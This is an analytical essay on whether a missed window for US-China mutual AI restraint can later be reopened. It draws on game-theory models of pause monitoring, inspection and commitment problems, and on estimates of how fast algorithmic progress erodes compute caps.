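# Whether a missed window for mutual AI restraint can later be reopened

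## What it means to miss a window and to reopen it

Mutual restraint in AI is an arrangement in which rivals each hold back some AI development on condition that the other does too. The most important rivals are the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest systems. Advocates often argue that there is a limited window for an agreement, after which the race will have gone too far for anyone to call it off. Whether they are right depends on which conditions must hold for the window to be open and on what "too far" means.

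### Leader, follower and the kinds of restraint

The United States leads China in AI capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many capability tests, has come from an American developer. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that it could reach nine months, and points to export controls, China's still-maturing chip industry, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

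By other measures, the two countries are much closer. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate based on LiveBench, a public benchmark on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which calls the gap "effectively closed". But a percentage gap on one test can shrink because every strong model is nearing the top of the scale. A lag in months is more useful to a negotiator because it gives a rough idea of how long a government could hold back alone before the other drew level.

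*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the main drivers of progress. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI, and the work they do is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. The American advantage over China in compute is roughly sixteen to one, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. China makes up part of the difference through diffusion, the spread of know-how from leading developers to others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be thirteen to fourteen months if they could not learn from American models, published techniques and efficiency gains that American companies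 have already proved.

Restraint can be slight or severe. A hotline over which two governments report AI accidents to each other stops no research and is easy to honour. A training cap goes further by forbidding any training run that uses more than an agreed number of FLOP. Yet Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a cap below what developers commonly use does not pause progress, because better data and algorithms keep raising what a given amount of compute can achieve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after three years a run at the cap matches what a run eight times as large would have produced at the start.

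For that reason, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) restricts research as well as chips. The proposal would introduce these restrictions in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency, because arms control has historically developed that way. A full pause is the most severe form of restraint. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in which both countries stop advancing capability but continue safety research. Gan's main example is Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, halt in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

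### Why rivals race when both would rather not

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how states that want only to be safe end up threatening one another. The security dilemma is that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that size could also seize German colonies and cut German trade. In the same way, a government that builds AI only to avoid falling behind gives its rival a reason to build faster.

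In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players is tempted to defect as well as afraid that the other will. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. Gan's illustrative payoffs for a single round of decisions show this structure, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
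| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. The leader therefore does better by advancing in either case. The same is true for the follower, so both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. Of that 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe (10 percent if both pause, 40 percent if both advance) and 0.6 from money that neither side spends on development. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, so only the order of the four payoffs should be trusted.

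Not every race is a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis also describes the stag hunt, in which both players most prefer joint cooperation and defect only for fear that the other will. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires something to limit the temptation to cheat. Jervis lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely in both games: larger gains from cooperating, smaller losses for a side that is cheated, smaller gains from cheating, larger losses when both defect, and a stronger expectation that the other will cooperate. Repetition also helps. Defection is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but cooperation can also be rational if the game repeats indefinitely. All five conditions can become more or less favorable during a race.

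### Three conditions behind one word

A window for an agreement is a period in which both rivals would accept that agreement and could keep to it. Each agreement has its own window, so the window for a hotline may be open while the window for a pause is shut.

Both governments must prefer the deal to carrying on without one. This condition may be harder for the US to meet than it looks. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would make a slowdown safe. Nobody had a clear answer, and the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A leader who always thinks a slightly larger lead would be safer will never want to sign.

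Each side must also be able to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the factors that determine whether states cooperate. Verification is difficult for AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers edited at RAND and Perry World House, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone". They argue that its military and civilian uses are so entangled that any inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival would also expose military and economic secrets.

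Finally, both leaders must be able to win support for the deal at home, from legislatures, ministries and industries, and the deal must survive the next change of government. Jervis notes that decision makers cannot bind their successors, and that pressure from a military-industrial complex makes cooperation especially hard even for states satisfied with the status quo. A race may also create new constituencies, meaning domestic groups with an interest in a policy and the means to press for it.

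The conditions for a window can hold at different times. Suppose that in the first year the governments of two countries, North and South, both fear an AI accident and both leaders have safe majorities, but inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is computing. By the sixth year, chips carry meters that both sides trust, but North's pension funds hold so many shares in AI companies that no leader there could stop AI development and stay in office. Each condition has held at some time, but they have never all held at once, so the window has never been open.

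Suppose instead that an accident in South frightens both publics, so that both governments want a deal and can win public support for it in the same month. By then, a dangerous training run fits in an ordinary warehouse, and neither side can find the other's warehouses. A deal has become politically possible only after the two sides lost the ability to verify it.

### Missed, reopened, foreclosed

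To miss a window is to let such a period end without an agreement. For example, North and South miss a window if all three conditions hold for eight months but their envoys spend ten months arguing over wording. A summit that produces nothing is a missed window only if the conditions were in place. The opinion piece *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls a moment for talks between Xi and Trump a "window of opportunity", so it may be describing only an occasion for talks.

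Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, offers a test for the first condition: an opportunity was missed if there was at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to having no agreement. Outsiders seldom have evidence at the time of what governments would have accepted. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues in effect that AI's early window was never open, because neither great power had a reason to offer terms the other could accept, governments disagreed about how much AI would matter, and their views were likely to shift faster than diplomats could draft agreements. Leicht expects narrow deals struck in the hours after a crisis. A War on the Rocks article warns instead that there is no perfect moment for arms control, and that waiting for relations to improve risks missing moments when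 both sides see benefits. If Leicht is right that there was no early chance to lose, the failures of those years reveal little about whether a lost chance can return.

A window reopens when an agreement becomes possible again after an earlier chance was lost, whether on the old terms or on weaker ones. Suppose North and South could once have banned any system above a certain capability. Ten years later, they might still agree to that ceiling. They might agree only to a higher ceiling, at the level both have already reached, or to a rule about who may use the systems the original ban would have prevented. Or they might not agree on any terms. Signing a weaker agreement can look like success even when most of what the original would have prevented has already happened.

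Lock-in is a state in which past choices make changing course costlier than it was at the start. A costlier deal can still be worth making, as the payoffs above show. Before these costs, a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each government than a race. If inspections, idle chips and compensation to industry cost each government 0.5 at first and 1.2 after five years of racing, the net gain shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3, but both still benefit from a deal. At a cost of 1.6, they don't. (Gan's model does this calculation with one such cost, that of monitoring.) Even then, a deal may become worthwhile again, since inspection can become cheaper and the race itself can become worse. If more danger and expense lower the payoff from racing from 1.0 to 0.4, the gain from pausing rises to 2.1 before costs, and a deal that costs 1.6 is worthwhile again. The window is foreclosed in the strict sense only if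 no terms, even weak ones, would leave both governments better off than racing, and nothing in prospect would change this.

A race can also end, and then it no longer matters how hard an agreement would have been to reach. A catastrophe that kills or disempowers humanity would leave no governments to negotiate, and a decisive winner would not need anyone's consent. If such an ending has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any year, the odds that the race is still running after ten years are about 60 percent; at 10 percent a year, they are about 35 percent. These rates are only illustrative, but any estimate of the chance of reopening a missed window has to account for the probability that the race will have ended. A foreseeable end also weakens cooperation before it arrives, because the prospect of future rounds is part of what makes cooperation rational.

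Researchers disagree about how likely a decisive victory is. In a collection of papers by Sarah Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most valuable tasks, would not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so even a state far ahead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, a country that loses the race would keep some bargaining power, and an agreement would still be possible after an apparent defeat. His argument gives no reason to worry less about accidents. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety, which could result in catastrophe. Kreps thinks a long, ambiguous run-up to such systems is more dangerous, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.

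### The foreclosure argument

The claim that a missed window cannot reopen is that the race closes it permanently while both rivals are still competing, not just that the race might end. The argument has the following steps.

1. Know-how spreads, and nobody can take it back. Each year of racing yields better algorithms that pass to other companies and countries, so a later agreement between the same two rivals covers a smaller part of the danger.
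2. Racing turns money into chips, data centres and power supply. The people who paid for them lose if the work stops, so the price of restraint rises with every year of building.
3. Verification weakens. As methods improve, forbidden work needs less compute and looks more like permitted work. Breakout, a secret or sudden return to forbidden development, becomes harder to spot, and the response window, the time a party has to detect and answer it before losing its position, gets shorter.
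4. Racing enlarges the constituencies that profit from it, and they gain the means to block any leader who wants to stop.
5. Nothing offsets these changes. Better inspection, fear after an accident and the sheer expense of the race do not lower the cost of agreement as fast as the four forces raise it.
6. The combined cost passes the point at which any terms, old or weaker, would leave both governments better off than racing, and it stays there.

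Therefore a window once missed does not reopen.

The first four premises concern whether the burden of an agreement is growing. Epoch AI provides some support for the first, finding that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. But the conclusion does not follow from these four premises alone, because the burden can grow every year without ever exceeding the benefit. The argument therefore also needs the fifth and sixth premises, which concern the burden's size. If the sixth is true only of the old terms, a later agreement would be worse, which is a real loss, but it would still be possible. The third premise also differs from those around it. A government willing to pay enough can compensate investors and buy off a lobby, but money cannot make it trust a promise that neither side can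 check.

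## A model of when a mutual pause can hold

Governments can use inspections to check a rival's promise, but inspections cost money and take time to find anything. Gan works out how much monitoring a mutual pause needs, how that amount changes while the pause lasts, and how much the two countries would be willing to pay for the monitoring.

In the model, a leader and a follower have already agreed to pause capability research, and either could secretly resume it. The agreement holds only if the honest side has enough time to discover a violation and restart its own programme.

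### How a follower catches up

Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they outdo human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles once a year.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research gets faster as its compute grows and its AI improves. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn, so diffusion fades and the follower must finish on its own research. If that research runs at a constant speed, the time to catch up is

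catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. Take a follower six months behind, with δ at about 13 percent and u at 3.9. In the first six months after the halt it covers only about 69 percent of the gap, and the rest takes another six months. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader a year.

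In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as its compute grows. Gan fits the follower's parameters to a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The fit implies that diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured either figure. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3.

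### Why the response window shrinks

If the follower breaks out of a mutual pause, the leader has to notice and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the restart takes. In the baseline, a restart is immediate, so the window is 12 months on the day the pause begins.

A pause stops capability research, but both countries keep installing chips to serve customers and run safety research. A follower that breaks the pause in the second year starts with the same capability as on the first day but far more compute. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

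An inspection standard that works at the start can therefore fail later. Suppose inspectors can reliably find a breakout within ten months. That is soon enough if the follower breaks out on the first day. But if it breaks out at month 12, it catches up in 8.61 months, before the inspectors report.

### The two bounds on monitoring

Gan includes this window in a game that the two governments play at a review date during the pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a breakout. If the follower agrees, each country loses 27 × m and then decides whether to comply or cheat. As in the earlier table, the payoffs are 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for waiting while the other advances.

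Monitoring has to make cheating unprofitable. A cheat whom inspectors catch within the window ends up in a race, worth 1.0, and one who escapes gets 3.2. The chance of escaping is e^(−m × window), so complying is at least as good as cheating when

m ≥ ln[(breakout − race) ÷ (cooperation − race)] ÷ window

In the baseline, the logarithm is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence needs 0.383 ÷ 12, or about 0.032 findings per month.

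Monitoring must also cost no more than cooperation is worth. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will accept monitoring only if

m ≤ (cooperation − race) ÷ cost per unit of monitoring

which comes to 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. The two bounds meet when the window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. This is the critical window. With a shorter one, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth.

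| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so cooperation is still barely worthwhile at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the two countries can sustain the pause. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would rather race than pay the inspectors.

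The extra months matter because a longer pause gives more time for safety research. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent with a 12-month mutual pause and 7 percent with a 24-month one. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the top of the scale. If the follower's programme stays dangerous until it also reaches the top, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

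Passing both tests doesn't guarantee cooperation, because both governments still do better by racing if each expects the other to cheat. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout has a 68 percent chance of succeeding, and only the size of the loss from a failed breakout deters cheating. Holding the chance of success to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings per month on the first day of the pause and cost 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth. Even if the two countries spent their whole gain from the pause on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Leaders who judge a treaty by whether inspectors would catch a cheat, as many legislators do, would reject the agreement that the model supports.

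### What moves the date

The table shows how the last workable date changes when one input changes and the others stay at baseline. The catch-up time needed equals the critical window plus any delay in restarting.

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Window at the start (months) | Pause holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 6.89 | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 12.0 | month 31.8 |
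| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | 12.0 | never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | 12.0 | month 25.5 |
| Follower gets 41 percent of its progress from diffusion, not 81 | 6.89 | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is six months behind | 6.89 | 4.4 | never starts |
| Equal rivals; a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | 12.0 | month 12.4 |
| Equal rivals; a six-month lead is decisive | 6.89 | 6.0 | never starts |

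The cost of monitoring has the largest effect. Halving it lets each country buy twice as much monitoring for the same money, which halves the critical window. Gan's calculation stops at month 31.8 because the time left in the planned 36-month pause is then shorter than a breakout would need. The pause holds only until month 10.9 if either the leader can restart in two months or compute doubles every three months instead of six.

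A treaty can also prolong the pause by requiring both sides to do the same safety research. In the baseline, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both do the same research and inspectors verify it, the simulated chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by 32 percent. Gan applies that cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which lowers it to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout becomes less attractive and monitoring more worthwhile, so the pause lasts until month 25.5. This gain holds unless verifying the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

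The closer a follower is to the leader, the sooner it can catch up. A follower that depends on diffusion slows down as it approaches a halted leader, but one with plenty of compute doesn't. Deterring a follower that has as much compute as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. Whether a pause with such a follower can start at all depends on the cost of inspection. Halving that cost lowers the minimum catch-up time a pause requires to 3.45 months, less than the 4.4 months this follower would take to catch up.

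When countries have equal capability, one that cheats is ahead from its first day of secret work, so whether a pause can hold depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a six-month lead is enough, no pause can start at the baseline cost. If it takes an 18-month lead, the pause holds until month 22.8, longer than in the baseline, where one country is clearly ahead.

The date also depends on the expected result of a race. If the leader expects to end up with 55 percent of strategic control instead of 50 percent, the follower gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, and the date moves earlier, to month 10.8.

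### When nobody would restart

Monitoring deters a breakout only if the honest side would resume racing after detecting one. In the baseline it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. But this threat becomes less convincing as racing becomes more dangerous.

If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 50 percent instead of 40, the payoff from racing is 0.7 under Gan's formulas, which makes the pause more valuable and lets it last until about month 28. But above roughly 53 percent, racing has a lower payoff than waiting, so the follower can break out knowing that the leader will do nothing, even if inspectors report it the next day. The earlier example where the payoff from racing fell to 0.4 has this problem, because the pause was more valuable but nobody in this game could enforce it.

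Gan runs the game with the risks from the simulations, in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a full pause 2.3 percent. At first the leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to restart becomes credible. The pause is then sustainable until month 10.4. The game doesn't explain what would hold the two countries to a pause for the first six months, when neither could punish a breakout.

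If unrestrained development carries a lower chance of catastrophe, 25 percent, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth much less. The pause then fails at month 0.1, or at month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

### Which inputs are assumed

Gan chose the values placed on survival and control, the risks in the game, and the cost of monitoring. These choices help set the critical window, so month 18.9 is an example, not a forecast. Gan also assumes that the leader's own response window, which applies if the leader is the one tempted to cheat, stays at 12 months. If that window instead shrinks as compute grows, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

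The most questionable assumption is that a follower wins something decisive by passing the leader's frozen frontier. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts and reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. So the breakout matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because a government could use it for a cyberattack.

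In the game, compute also grows at the same rate whatever the countries agree. A real pause might make investors less keen to build data centres, so the window would shrink more slowly. The game leaves out false alarms, which would make a pause harder to keep, and repeated renewals, which could make it easier.

The general pattern depends less on these choices. As long as the follower's research capacity grows and its target stays fixed, the time it needs to catch up shrinks each month. A slower takeoff, in which full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, moves the last workable date only to month 19.1. But the model gives no reason to think a pause could last the five years of Plan A.

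### What carries over to a late signing

Time in this model runs only during a pause that both countries have agreed to. Gan does not model a treaty signed late, so what follows is an inference from the model's formulas.

A larger stock of compute does not by itself shorten the window. If the two countries race for another year before they sign, the follower has more compute to break out with, but the leader's frontier has also advanced and takes more compute to reach. These changes cancel exactly if we ignore diffusion and the follower keeps the same lag in months and the same share of the leader's research capacity. With diffusion, they nearly cancel. In a full-speed race the leader's catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, whereas 18 months of pausing cut it to 7.1. In the baseline, the countries can therefore still sign late, but the pause would be shorter. If they signed when the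 window was 9.9 months, it would stay above the critical length for about a year, compared with 18.9 months if they signed at the start.

Convergence between the rivals does more damage to a pause. Gan gives a formula for how far behind a follower must be for a pause to start at all, if the follower relies only on its own research.

| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Lag needed for a pause to start |
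|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| One half | 7.3 months |
| One quarter | 4.9 months |
| One sixteenth | 2.3 months |

The first three rows are Gan's, and the last comes from putting one sixteenth into the same formula. Diffusion would speed up the follower, so the true lags are longer. The comparison with real countries is also loose because the formula concerns research at a capability level no one has reached yet.

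Still, the table shows how a delay could rule out a pause. The United States currently has about sixteen times China's compute and an average lead of seven months, comfortably more than the 2.3 months needed. If China reached half of American compute and the lag stayed at seven months, a pause could no longer start unless monitoring cost less than the baseline. But if monitoring cost half as much by then, a lag of 4.3 months would be enough even between countries with equal compute. Whether a late pause is feasible therefore depends on whether monitoring gets cheaper faster than the rivals converge.

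### When inspection endangers the inspected

Gan counts monitoring as a resource cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat that cost as negligible compared with the cost of arming. They argue that the real obstacle is what inspectors learn, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. To hold, an agreement needs enough transparency that the first state would expect to be caught if it cheated, but not so much that the second would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. If inspectors need to visit ten sites a year to deter cheating, and the inspected state is safe with up to 20 visits, any number from 10 to 20 will work. If deterrence needs 30 visits, no number will work, whatever the two states would pay.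 The main results also hold when Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, as in an AI race.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible, even if cheating would bring a quick and decisive advantage. With enough inspection, the other side would see the cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming until then. In Gan's model, by contrast, a strong temptation to cheat and a short window can rule out a pause. The results differ mostly because of the cost of monitoring. If that cost is close to zero, Gan's critical window is too, and a pause could last much longer than 18.9 months.

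The main example is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The sites inspectors most needed to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Both governments would have been better off with a verified agreement, but inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington might have led to Saddam's death.

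The conflict can ease even if the rivals still don't trust each other. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

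Together, the two models imply that a government could be willing to pay for a longer pause but unable to permit the inspections it would require. In Gan's baseline, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout doubles over two years, from 0.032 to 0.067 findings per month. If neither country could safely allow more than 0.045, the pause would end soon after month 12, well before it became too expensive.

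### When power is shifting

Even perfect inspection that was free and harmless would leave a problem that Powell (2006) describes in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Powell assumes that both states know everything about each other, so neither can cheat in secret. They can still fail to agree if the balance of power is about to change. A state that is weak now but will later be strong needs to offer its rival enough to keep the peace. Much of that offer has to be promises about the future, which the state will want to renegotiate once it is strong. Its rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

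Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the amount that peace saves. In Powell's simplest case, with patient states, the condition for war is

shift × (1 − loss) > loss

where the shift is the change in the rising state's chance of winning a war and the loss is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, the declining state attacks when it expects the other's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys only a tenth, a rise of about 11 points is enough.

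A pause in AI could raise the same difficulty. Suppose American leaders expect China to close most of the gap in chips over the next five years. They might believe that China will keep every term of a pause and still refuse it, because a China with as many chips as the United States could later demand better terms. Racing ahead would let them use the American advantage while it lasted. Better verification would not help, since neither side is hiding anything. This application extends Powell's model, in which states choose between bargaining and war. A race is much less destructive than war at first, and in his formula a smaller loss from conflict makes it easier for bargaining to break down.

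Large economic shifts of this kind may be uncommon. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large, rapid ones "exceedingly rare". Powell's condition concerns the speed of the change as well as its size, so a decade of gradual catching up is less dangerous than a sudden jump. The argument is therefore strongest for people who expect AI to transform military power within a few years, and much weaker for those who expect it to spread slowly through the economy.

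Powell also describes how peace can fail without any shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, whereas eliminating the threat might cost a great deal once. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Gan's upper bound on monitoring follows a similar logic, except that the alternative is a race instead of a war. A pause that both countries could afford for two years may be unaffordable if nobody knows when it will end.

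Gan's and Powell's arguments have opposite implications for a late agreement. In Gan's, convergence shortens the response window, which makes a pause harder to enforce. In Powell's, once the rivals have converged and neither expects to overtake the other, the leader no longer has a temporary advantage to exploit, and a promise made now is more likely to suit both sides later. An agreement may be hardest to sign while the follower is still catching up quickly, because the leader fears losing its advantage and the response window is already getting shorter.

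## Algorithmic know-how that cannot be taken back

The first premise of the foreclosure argument is that know-how spreads and nobody can take it back, so a late agreement covers less of the danger. How much less depends largely on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

Finke points out that a cap on FLOP becomes less effective as methods and data improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this effect using "effective compute", which is the number of operations performed multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of that year has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24. The same gain also improves the best model someone could train on hardware too small for inspectors to notice.

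The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, because much of the gain seems to come from data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If the compute requirement fell tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. They also use distillation, which can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it copied with 3 percent of the training compute.

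### How fast the requirement falls

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance is usually estimated to fall threefold each year. That figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. A 2025 study, also led by Ho and mostly covering pre-training, gives a sixfold annual fall, with a confidence interval of 2 to 50 across families of models. Neither study captures much of post-training, in which developers refine the model further, for example by training it to reason through problems. The Epoch AI article gives a guess of about tenfold a year once all training compute is counted, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

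*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures. For a given score on an index of ten common benchmarks, it identifies each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell. Across a dozen scores and models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall is 16-fold per year and the weighted average is about 60-fold.

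The data behind these lines are thin. For one score, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 a year, based on two models released five weeks apart, and for another it fell by a factor of 30,000. A commenter on the full post objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The commenter withdrew the claim after a new calculation without those models left the median at 16 and lowered the average from about 60 to 44. Other objections still stand. Developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and newer models do more of their reasoning when people use them, which moves some of the compute out of training. The commenter still thought a factor of 3 a year was too low, and forecast that one high score would take about 13 times less compute within a year. MIRI's overall guess is 20, with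 an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the leader's next model. Catch-up progress is how quickly an existing capability becomes cheap for everyone else. It can be faster because followers can distil from the leader's model and already know that the capability is possible. The figures of 16 and 60 measure catch-up progress, which is also the kind that weakens a fixed limit.

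### When a capability falls below the monitoring line

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and that inspectors monitor every run above 10^22. The ban is meaningful as long as a forbidden capability needs more compute than an unmonitored developer can use. The time until it no longer does is

years = ln(cap ÷ monitoring line) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

Here the cap is 100 times the monitoring line, and ln(100) is 4.61.

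| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the estimate measures | Years until 10^24 FLOP becomes 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Mostly pre-training, later study | 2.6 |
| 10 times | One author's guess for all training compute | 2.0 |
| 16 times | Catch-up, 2023–2025, median | 1.7 |
| 60 times | Catch-up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 1.1 |

A run of 10^22 FLOP is small enough that eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips could finish it in about two weeks at their rated speed.

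The calculation assumes that governments never revise the cap, that the secret developer knows the best current methods, and that capability depends only on training compute. It also assumes that progress continues at its old rate under the treaty and saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. The last assumption is doubtful. Epoch AI cites experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. To reach the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, although no experiment went beyond 10^18 FLOP.

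If savings are that much smaller in small runs, each new improvement saves less as the compute requirement shrinks, and the requirement would take longer to fall to the monitoring line than the table suggests. Some of the measured progress may also depend on developers building ever larger models, which a cap would stop. But better data might be just as useful at any scale, so it is hard to say how much longer the decline would take.

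Governments could respond by lowering the limit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it. But each reduction would bring smaller installations under inspection. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and the two governments sign three years late, they need a cap of about 3.7 × 10^22 to forbid what 10^24 would have forbidden at the start. To keep the same margin between the cap and the monitoring threshold, they would have to monitor runs of 3.7 × 10^20, which eight H100s could finish in about 13 hours. They could instead reopen the window on weaker terms by keeping the cap at 10^24, which would now permit models that would have needed 27 times as much compute three years earlier.

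### How know-how reaches the followers

The short lags of open-weight models (about four months) and Chinese developers (about seven) are weak evidence for the fast estimates. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would take two and a half years to match the leader's current model if the compute required fell threefold a year, but only eight months if it fell sixtyfold. But the sixteen-to-one ratio between the United States and China compares national totals, and a Chinese company can put a larger share of its chips into one training run.

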